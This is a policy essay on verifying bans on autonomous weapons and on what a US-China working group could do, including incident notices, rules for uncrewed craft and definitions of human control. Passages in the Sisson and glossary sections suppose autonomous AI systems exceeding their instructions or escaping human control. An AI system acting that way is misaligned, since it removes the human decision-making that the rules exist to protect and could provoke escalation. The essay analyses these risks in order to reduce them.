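An autonomous weapon may differ from a human-operated one only in its software. Suppose Chinese inspectors examine a drone at an American base. In one version, the drone's computer marks possible targets and waits for the operator to choose. After an update, the computer chooses. The inspectors could take the drone apart and find the same camera, computer and warhead in both cases. Kallenborn (2025) points out in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* that autonomy may even be a setting that a soldier can change.

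Inspectors could ask for a weapon's code, but armies would almost certainly refuse. An expert told FlightGlobal that it is difficult, "if not impossible", to share the code without revealing the weapon's technical specifications. The code would show what the weapon looks for, and so how to hide from it. Even full access would prove little, because the owner could load different software as soon as the inspectors left. *Arms Control of Unmanned Weapons Systems*, from JAPCC, a NATO-accredited centre on air power, says that an inspection gives only a snapshot when a weapon's payload and software are easy to replace. Even Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, considers it virtually impossible to confirm in advance that a drone cannot attack by itself.

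Two honest inspectors could also read the same code and disagree about whether the weapon is fully autonomous. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) finds no accepted benchmark for deciding this, partly because autonomy comes in degrees.

A much broader ban would be easier to verify but harder for countries to accept. ICRAC (2018), a committee of scientists and other experts who want to restrict military robots, says that inspectors could readily verify a ban on all armed vehicles without a crew by looking for bomb bays, gun mounts and other visible features. But about 40 countries already have armed drones, according to Altmann, and won't give them up soon. A politically more realistic ban would allow remotely controlled drones and forbid autonomous ones, but inspectors can't see the difference.

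### Checking after an attack

Altmann would therefore have inspectors examine past attacks. Altmann and the physicist Mark Gubrud proposed a method in 2013, which works roughly like this:

1. The army records what the operator saw and did, including a video of the operator's hands on the controls. The drone keeps its own record of when it fired. The army keeps both records.
2. A computer turns each record into a short code. Changing any part of the record would change the code, but nobody can reconstruct the record from it.
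3. The control station sends its code to the drone by radio, which also shows that the two had a working link.
4. An international organisation collects the codes. Months later it asks for some of the original records and checks that they still produce the same codes.

The method is promising because it makes detection more likely without exposing much. A year-old video of an attack is far less useful to an enemy than current targeting software. But a matching code proves only that nobody has altered a record, so an army could hide an autonomous attack by not recording it. Altmann also accepts that weapons that destroy themselves when they attack, such as loitering munitions, need a different arrangement.

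Kallenborn would also examine wreckage. A captured drone that had no means of receiving commands very probably operated by itself, while one without a chip designed for AI probably didn't. Behaviour can also provide clues, because a few operators could not steer hundreds of drones that all adapt to events at once. But military drones may destroy themselves or encrypt their data, and many piloted drones will have AI chips for navigation or image processing.

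These methods work only after someone has used the weapon. The United States and China are not fighting each other, so they would learn little about each other's forces this way until a war began. American strikes in other countries would be an exception, but American officials would have little interest in a rule under which only American attacks came up for review.

A rule about equipment could offer more in peacetime. The World Economic Forum (2022) published a proposal to build remotely piloted weapons with no connection between the onboard processor and the firing circuit. A software update alone could not make such weapons autonomous, and inspectors might be able to check the wiring without reading the code.

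*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers special chips that would prove a system follows agreed rules. It leaves open how to prevent an army from replacing the chip in a war, and how another country could check the chip's installation without learning too much about the weapon. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that inspections of military factories could be feasible in two to four years, but expects loss of privacy and a lack of political will to be large obstacles.

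Downs and colleagues describe an encouraging precedent in the regulation of oil tankers. From 1954 governments limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, where hardly anyone was watching, and discharges remained far above the limit. In 1978 governments began to require separate tanks for ballast water. Port officials could see whether a ship had them and detain it if it did not, which cost the owner some $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect. The new rule worked because inspectors could both see violations and punish the owners, but nobody can punish the Chinese or American armed forces in this way.

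### Weapons or models first

The main objection to starting with autonomous weapons is that even a rule inspectors could check would require armies to give up something useful in combat, particularly against an enemy that jams radios. Some Chinese specialists would rather start elsewhere. In *What Topics Can Be Discussed in the China-U.S. Artificial Intelligence Dialogue*, an article written after the Woodside summit and translated by CSIS, researchers at Tsinghua University see some consensus on defence but expect more from subjects such as crime and terrorism.

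Xiao reached a similar conclusion in September 2026. She considers the misuse of AI by non-state actors the most promising subject for early cooperation, and thinks the effects of AI on children and jobs may be the least sensitive subjects. She doesn't list autonomous weapons. The subjects publicly named for the AI Dialogue also include model misuse but not autonomous weapons, so the two governments seem to have made much the same choice.

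The choice may partly reflect who runs the talks, since a Treasury secretary has more reason to discuss hackers than missiles. And the leaders' more specific statements on AI have been about armed force, covering nuclear weapons in 2024 and, according to Bessent, major military operations in 2026. On misuse, they have so far agreed only to talk and to warn each other of incidents.

Talks on model misuse can also be sensitive because they raise the question of who leads in AI, even though the subject looks less threatening than weapons. Many Chinese models are open, so terrorists can download them as easily as anyone else, and a serious discussion of misuse would have to address that. Brookings warns that China would see American pressure to restrict open models as an attempt to hold back its AI industry.

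The objection is convincing against early limits on useful autonomous weapons. It is weaker against talks about accidents, tests or definitions, because these would not require either military to fight with fewer weapons.

### Agreements that change little

Those easier subjects raise a different doubt. Downs and colleagues describe a school board member who supports cuts to music lessons. She attends concerts in her own district and in one that has kept its budget, and counts the mistakes. Both orchestras make very few, although hers has lost 75 percent of its rehearsals, so she concludes that rehearsals are unnecessary. But her orchestra may have switched to easier pieces.

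Governments also choose which agreements to attempt. Downs and colleagues measure an agreement's depth by how much it changes what countries would have done without it. Many treaties have excellent compliance because they are shallow. SALT II, an American-Soviet treaty of 1979, limited missile launchers and bombers but allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent, which closely matched what both sides were planning.

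Deeper agreements need stronger punishments, because countries gain more by cheating on them. In an example about trade, Downs and colleagues calculate that two countries can sustain a 5 percent cut in tariffs if each punishes a violation for two periods. Even the threat of permanent punishment can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. Similarly, in Coe and Vaynman's model, the more a country would gain by cheating, the better the other side must be at detecting it.

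By this measure, most of the US-China agreements are very shallow. China's proposed ban on autonomous weapons would be even shallower, and both countries would probably fully obey it.

But depth is a poor measure of some agreements. Downs and colleagues distinguish problems in which each side would gain by cheating from those in which both mainly need to coordinate, and their argument is about the first kind. Warning the other side that an AI system has escaped control is closer to a coordination problem, since neither government wants an accidental war, though Chinese leaders have sometimes seen an advantage in leaving calls unanswered. A channel for reporting such incidents can still be worth having even if neither country changes its weapons.

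An agreement that requires armies to give up little may still do a lot of good for other people, as the 1963 treaty did by reducing fallout. Downs and colleagues see nothing wrong with shallow agreements, but they object to treating high compliance with them as proof that deeper ones would work without enforcement.

Supporters of narrow talks also hope that easy agreements will lead to harder ones. Downs and colleagues accept that cooperation may begin this way, and the first limits on American and Soviet missiles in 1972 came before the much deeper treaty of 1987. But the Soviet political system was changing by then, so it is hard to know how much the earlier agreements contributed. The test ban is a less encouraging precedent, because underground testing continued for decades afterwards.

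## What a working group on autonomous weapons could do

Neither government has publicly proposed a working group on autonomous weapons, so the detailed ideas for one come from scholars and former officials. Most of these ideas concern accidents, definitions and a few uses of AI that both countries might agree to rule out, and almost none would stop either military from building anything.

### Sisson and Jiang on cyberattacks and red lines

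The most recent proposals are in two papers Brookings published in September 2026, shortly before Xi visited Washington. Melanie Sisson, a senior fellow at Brookings, wrote the American paper, and Tianjiao Jiang, an associate professor at Fudan University, wrote the Chinese one. Neither government has publicly endorsed the papers, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

Sisson wants only humans to be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous program might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the country under attack might not be able to tell whether anyone had ordered the attack. A government whose nuclear communications are failing also has to consider whether a nuclear strike will follow, so a mistake involving those systems could be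 worse than almost any other.

Jiang proposes explicit red lines that would prohibit AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems. Jiang would also protect energy, finance and healthcare networks, and wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control" so that the two countries cannot use the term for different amounts of autonomy.

Jiang also proposes a military hotline for AI incidents, such as an automatic cyber response that the other country takes for an attack. A caller could explain that the operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. Lawfare has suggested a simpler version, in which the two governments agree to discuss AI incidents on their existing hotlines.

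### Kahl's eight measures

In November 2025, four members of the same unofficial dialogue had discussed military measures in more detail. Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* divides an AI crisis into four phases. A technical failure or a government's decision starts it, a machine acts, the action does harm, and the harmed country responds. If the response also relies on AI, another machine could fail.

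A working group couldn't deal with every possible cause at once. Sisson gives three ways to rank them: by probability times seriousness, by the number of scenarios in which a type of system could cause a crisis, or by how soon a technology will be ready for military use. She concedes that there is no accepted way to estimate the probabilities. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua thinks ranking by readiness may be the most practical, as long as officials also watch for newer technologies that suddenly come into use. A group of officers ranking by readiness would probably start with drones and uncrewed boats.

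Colin Kahl, who was the Pentagon's policy chief under Biden, responded with eight measures.

| Kahl's measure | Likely cost to each side |
|---|---|
| A shared list of the ways AI can fail and of incident types | Almost none |
| Shared definitions of dangerous AI-enabled military actions | Less room to argue after an incident |
| Exchange of testing principles and procedures, but not code | Shows how carefully it tests |
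| Notice of exercises with drone swarms and similar forces, then a report on safety lessons | Reveals dates and some problems |
| Standard messages when an AI-enabled system has unintended effects | An early admission |
| No use of AI to fake official messages, and agreed ways to verify text and voice | A means of deception |
| Human approval for any use of weapons in peacetime encounters | Automatic fire near the other side's forces |
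| No use of AI to interfere with the other's nuclear command | An option in war |

The rule on peacetime encounters looks the most useful. It would require a person to approve any use of weapons when, for example, a Chinese fighter intercepts an American aircraft or one navy shadows another. Commanders would lose little, because they don't want to start a fight on a routine patrol and the rule wouldn't apply in a war. A captain who left a ship's automatic gun in automatic mode near Chinese aircraft would arguably break the rule, but might be too slow to stop a real missile with it switched off. Officers could exempt defence against incoming missiles, much as the American directive exempts it from senior review.

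Kahl's rule on nuclear command is stricter than Sisson's or Jiang's, which would still allow an AI-enabled attack if a person ordered it. Either country could break any of the three rules by accident because, as Sun points out, some satellite links serve both nuclear and conventional forces. An American officer who approves a cyberattack on a Chinese military satellite may not know that it also carries nuclear orders, and China is very unlikely to provide a list of the satellites that do. The two governments could reduce this danger by naming a few types of system that are always off limits, such as early-warning satellites.

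Notice of exercises is probably the least promising option for now, because it closely resembles the 2023 American proposal on missile launches, which China never answered.

Xiao Qian's reply (2025) is more about politics than weapons. It suggests four steps: managing the competition so that neither country treats it as a fight for survival, setting red lines, working together on AI safety, and helping developing countries use AI. Xiao uses "red lines" to mean subjects too sensitive for cooperation, whereas Jiang and Sun mean uses of AI that both countries would forbid. An American and a Chinese official could therefore both ask for red lines on autonomous weapons, one wanting a ban and the other wanting to keep the subject off the agenda. But Xiao warns both governments against constantly adding to the list of subjects closed to cooperation, and she would begin with less sensitive exchanges,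 such as those on safety principles and best practices.

Most of these proposals are confidence-building measures, though the bans on certain cyberattacks come closer to arms control. Lonergan cites a 2021 Chinese position paper that lists strategic miscalculation and conflict escalation among the risks of military AI. American officials who want to discuss accidents could start from China's own text, which might avoid some of the suspicion that American drafts have met.

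### Rules for uncrewed ships and aircraft

*AI and International Stability* (CNAS, 2021), by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, proposed rules for encounters between machines. A government can tell a ship's captain to defend its territorial claims without starting a war, and the captain will understand, but software follows its programming even when the situation has changed. If a machine has lost contact with its operators, they can't call it back, and the other side may not be able to tell whether anyone intended what it did.

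Horowitz and Scharre suggest "rules of the road" for autonomous systems, markings that show how autonomous a system is, and areas that such systems may not enter. They also recommend direct talks between militaries, so that one side could ask how a new vehicle is likely to behave. *Artificial intelligence and the future of strategic stability* calls a text of this kind an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the 1972 agreement between the American and Soviet navies.

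The agreements China and India signed in 1996 and 2005 offer some evidence that such rules can help even when relations are terrible. In the border clashes of 2020, soldiers on both sides generally avoided using firearms, as the agreements required, and Horowitz and Scharre think this probably reduced the number of deaths.

Navies might dislike having to use the markings, because a light showing that nobody is controlling a boat could encourage someone to steal it. A signal for emergencies would be easier to accept. CNAS (2024) proposes that uncrewed craft have a way to indicate a loss of control, along with standard signals for normal use. Ordinary ships that can't manoeuvre at night already show two red lights, one above the other.

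CNAS also suggests closing some areas to armed uncrewed craft, but this would be difficult in the South China Sea. If the United States agreed to keep such craft away from a reef that China claims, Beijing could present this as acceptance of the claim.

The quickest way to introduce new signals would be to amend the existing US-China agreements to cover uncrewed craft, as the full article in War on the Rocks recommends. The officers who review the rules for ships and aircraft twice a year could draft the amendment, so the two governments wouldn't need a new working group.

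### The Brookings-Tsinghua talks and their glossaries

Brookings and CISS, a centre at Tsinghua, run the unofficial dialogue behind many of these ideas. It had held nine rounds by February 2024, according to CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024), and 14 by June 2026. The experts spend part of their time defining terms. At the twelfth round, in Munich in February 2025, the two sides proposed 20 terms and each side defined nine of them, according to CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025).

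Each side writes its own glossary, so neither has to compromise on wording, and readers can compare the entries. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) gained new entries in 2025 and January 2026. It draws on government publications where possible but isn't an official text.

The American and Chinese experts define "meaningful human control", the term Jiang wants the two countries to define together, differently. The American entry calls for trained, informed operators and a tested weapon but doesn't specify when an operator has to act. Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) notes that the phrase is not an official military term. The Chinese experts take it to mean that people confirm what a weapon is doing at critical points, such as when it verifies a target and just before it strikes.

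The munition described earlier, which searches for one model of tank and has a recall button, could meet the American definition if it were reliable and the soldier using it knew the area well enough to judge that an attack would be lawful. It would fail the Chinese definition because nobody confirms the tank before the strike. An untested weapon whose poorly trained operator approves every target on a screen might meet the Chinese definition but not the American one.

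The Chinese experts are also stricter on this point than their own government, whose 2022 working paper would allow a lawful munition that humans can recall. If a Chinese official agreed to "meaningful human control", Americans would have to ask whether the official meant that a human must confirm each strike beforehand or only that a human must be able to shut the weapon off.

A working group could avoid the phrase altogether by taking ten real or imagined weapons and answering the same questions about each one: whether a person must confirm the target, whether a person must be able to stop the attack, and what that person has to know. Each government would answer separately, as the experts did with their glossaries. This would take a few meetings and reveal no code, and the answers would show which weapons the two countries already treat alike.

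### An illustration: a collision in the South China Sea

The incident and deadlines below are imaginary, and no such procedure exists. The example shows what officers would need to have settled in advance.

An uncrewed American patrol boat is sailing at night through waters that China claims and the United States considers international. A Chinese drone circles low to film it. The boat turns, and the drone hits its mast and falls into the sea. The boat loses its main antenna but keeps moving. American officers see their boat go silent next to a Chinese aircraft, and Chinese officers see their drone disappear next to an American vessel.

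Identification should take only minutes. The boat detects that it has lost contact, stops its engines, locks its weapons and shows the agreed signal for loss of control. A small backup radio broadcasts its nationality and position. The crew of a nearby Chinese coastguard ship can then tell that the boat's failure to answer their calls isn't deliberate. When another Chinese drone approaches to inspect the boat, the boat can't fire at it, because both countries have accepted Kahl's rule on human approval.

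Each military has one hour to send a written notice. Qi Haotian, a security scholar at Peking University, argues in the collection by Xiao and colleagues that such a channel should clarify what happened and not try to settle blame. He lists what the two sides should be able to exchange quickly. The table applies his list to the American notice.

| Item on Qi's list | American notice |
|---|---|
| Time window | 2.05 to 2.15 a.m. |
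| Affected sector | One uncrewed patrol boat |
| Confidence in attribution | High that a Chinese drone hit the boat; cause of the collision unknown |
| Signs of spoofing | None found yet; navigation signals under review |
| Steps to contain the incident | Boat set to stop without contact; two similar boats called back |

Qi wrote his list for AI incidents in general, so naval officers would add position and course. "Spoofing" here would include false satellite signals that cause a boat to miscalculate its position. The Chinese duty officer only has to confirm that the notice has arrived, which he could do without waiting for his leaders. A notice sent through the 48-hour procedure for the existing defence hotline would arrive too late to calm the situation.

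Within a day, each government gives one of four explanations for its craft's manoeuvre: a person ordered it, software chose it within its instructions, the craft malfunctioned or had lost contact, or the government doesn't know yet. In this case, the Americans say the boat's software turned it to avoid a fishing boat. The Chinese say a pilot was steering the drone and misjudged its height.

This is the hardest step, because each government has reasons to lie and the other can't easily check. A navy that had ordered its boat to ram something could blame the software. The agreement should therefore hold the boat's owner responsible whether or not it blames the software, so that it gains less by lying. The form should also include a question about whether a person could have intervened. Sun warns that the human role in many systems is often reduced to "formal approval or symbolic oversight",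 and an operator watching forty boats at once might have had no real chance to stop the one involved.

The form should avoid the phrase "loss of control", even though the boat's emergency signal is called that. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of the phrase in Chinese writing on AI. The Chinese experts' entry covers both a machine that stops following its rules and people losing the ability to manage it. The American entry covers only a system that people can't direct or oversee. If a drone flew above its programmed height limit while its pilot could still call it back, it would be out of control under the Chinese entry but probably not under the American one.

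Recovering the wreckage may cause more trouble than the collision, because each military would like to examine the other's craft. China seized an American underwater drone in 2016 and returned it five days later. The procedure could give each owner three days to collect its own craft while the other side's ships kept a set distance away. It would also have to state that a recovery doesn't affect anyone's claim to the waters. Even so, China might not let an American salvage ship work in waters it claims, in which case the two sides could ask a civilian tug from a third country to collect both craft.

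The review would take place at the next meeting of the maritime group. Each side would bring radar tracks and radio records, which the other side has mostly seen already, and neither would need to show its software. The officers might agree on a minimum height for drones that fly over uncrewed boats. They might also find that the boat's turn was correct under normal navigation rules but impossible for a pilot to predict. The Americans could then programme it to signal before turning.

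The procedure would work best for accidents that happen when tensions are low. CNAS notes that such measures may be ineffective in scenario exercises once a full-blown crisis has begun. If Chinese leaders wanted to keep Washington uncertain, they could refuse to go beyond the automatic confirmation. But most collisions would probably happen in ordinary times, and officers who had used the forms for small accidents would at least know whom to contact after a large one.

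### Who would have to be in the room

A working group on autonomous weapons would need officers who operate uncrewed craft, engineers who test them, military lawyers, and someone with the authority to change orders. A group on another subject would need different people. For example, the Center for American Progress, a think tank in Washington, has proposed a working group in which the two governments would share how they use tests and restrictions to control the pace of frontier AI. That group would need model evaluators.

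Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both governments, where the officials who understand advanced AI best often have little power over it, while those with power can't evaluate it. For example, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre knows more about frontier models than any other American agency but can't block a release. In April 2026, the White House removed the centre's new head after four days.

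The gap is probably smaller for weapons. The Pentagon employs both the people who test autonomous weapons and the officials who approve them, and China's armed forces presumably do too. But an engineer who knows how a drone chooses its targets also knows its weaknesses, so neither military is likely to send that engineer to meet the other side.

China's obvious diplomatic representative is the Foreign Ministry's arms-control department, which handles AI alongside nuclear weapons and missiles. Its deputy head, Li Chijiang, led the Chinese delegation to the military AI summit in A Coruña, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. These officials know the subject, but Asia Society says the ministry lacks the rank, technical capacity and budget to direct the armed forces. The People's Liberation Army follows AI through its own channel,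 which leads to the Central Military Commission, the party body that commands the army. If the commission sent nobody to the working group, Chinese diplomats could agree to a form for incident notices, but Chinese naval officers might have no orders to use it.

The United States has no single office equivalent to the arms-control department. The Straits Times reports that responsibility for AI in national security is split among the National Security Council, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies. Asia Society considers the State Department's arms-control bureau the natural choice to handle the arms-control side of a dialogue, but doubts that an arms-control framework would suit talks on commercial models. The Treasury leads instead, and Bessent's small staff will be stretched to coordinate all the agencies that want to take part.

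A group on autonomous weapons could go in one of three places.

| Home | Who would lead | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Dialogue | Bessent and He Lifeng | Direct access to both presidents | No sign of military officers; depends on trade talks |
| Maritime safety talks | The two militaries | Officers already review encounter rules | Too narrow for cyberattacks or nuclear command |
| New arms-control group | State Department and Chinese Foreign Ministry | Specialists in weapons agreements | Diplomats can't give the armed forces orders |

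The maritime talks are the best place to start, because their members could write the rules for uncrewed craft and then use them. The comparison of ten weapons needs lawyers and arms-control diplomats, who could join the talks for that item. A ban on AI-enabled attacks on nuclear command would have to come from the presidents or their envoys, as the Lima statement did. Asia Society also expects a layered arrangement for AI in general to emerge, though not for at least one or two years. Godek and Elmgren would divide their proposed dialogue on AI incidents into subgroups, each with its own lead agencies.

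A useful mandate would fit on half a page. The presidents could give the group a year to extend the encounter rules to uncrewed craft, agree on the form for incident notices, and publish each side's answers on the ten weapons. They could exclude source code, limits on the number of weapons, and export controls. These exclusions would make it easier for both militaries to attend, but they would leave the group unable to address the spread of autonomous weapons.

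### Objections and replies

Either side could use the talks to gather intelligence. Kahl warns that the openness needed to build confidence may create "real or perceived security vulnerabilities and espionage concerns". Even a question can reveal a military's interests, since an officer who asks what a drone does when it loses satellite navigation has shown an interest in jamming it. Much of the proposed work would avoid this problem, because radar tracks of a collision and the text of a legal standard contain few secrets. The United States publishes its directive and many of its audits, while China publishes very little, so the Americans would probably learn more from an equal exchange. That gives Beijing more reason to worry, which may make the talks harder to arrange.

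Talks might also slow one side down while the other keeps building. Trump has warned that broad restraints could give China an advantage. Horowitz and Scharre accept that a country that gave up a capability, trusting a code of conduct, would be exposed if the other side cheated, and they think democracies are more likely to comply with what they sign. This is a serious objection to limits on weapons, but notices and definitions don't require anyone to stop work. Washington could guard against Chinese delay by not making any American programme wait for the talks. Horowitz and Scharre also warn that militaries that fear being second may skip tests and deploy unsafe systems. An exchange on testing procedures might slightly reduce the pressure to rush on both sides.

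Some American officials may fear that asking for talks would look weak, especially to Chinese strategists who treat a crisis as a chance to show resolve. If the group met every May and November, neither side would have to ask for a meeting, which would largely remove this problem. Horowitz and Scharre add that officers in private talks are under less pressure to look strong than leaders speaking in public. The American navy kept meeting its Soviet counterpart during Reagan's naval build-up, and Moscow is unlikely to have seen those meetings as a sign of weakness.

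The objection about the United Nations is harder to answer. Other countries could reasonably suspect the two largest military powers of writing rules to suit themselves. Horowitz and Scharre describe how governments have gone "forum shopping" on cyber issues, starting rival talks that have achieved little. The American delegation in Geneva already cited the Shenzhen discussion in November 2026 while opposing binding rules, so a bilateral group could become an excuse to block a treaty.

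Chinese scholars seem aware of the problem. Sun denies that cooperation on AI would create a "G2", a club of two that decides for everyone else. He would ask Britain, France and Russia to adopt the Lima principle, and would also take it to the United Nations. Jiang wants governments to agree on red lines for military AI within the UN framework, according to Fudan University.

If the bilateral group writes signals for uncrewed boats, it won't compete with the UN talks in Geneva, where nobody is negotiating such signals, and other navies could adopt them later. A joint definition of autonomous weapons would be riskier. The UN experts have until 2028 to work out an instrument, and a narrow definition from Washington and Beijing could settle much of its content before other countries had a say. The two governments could reduce that risk by publishing their separate answers on the ten weapons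 and sending them to the UN experts, without agreeing on a definition of their own.
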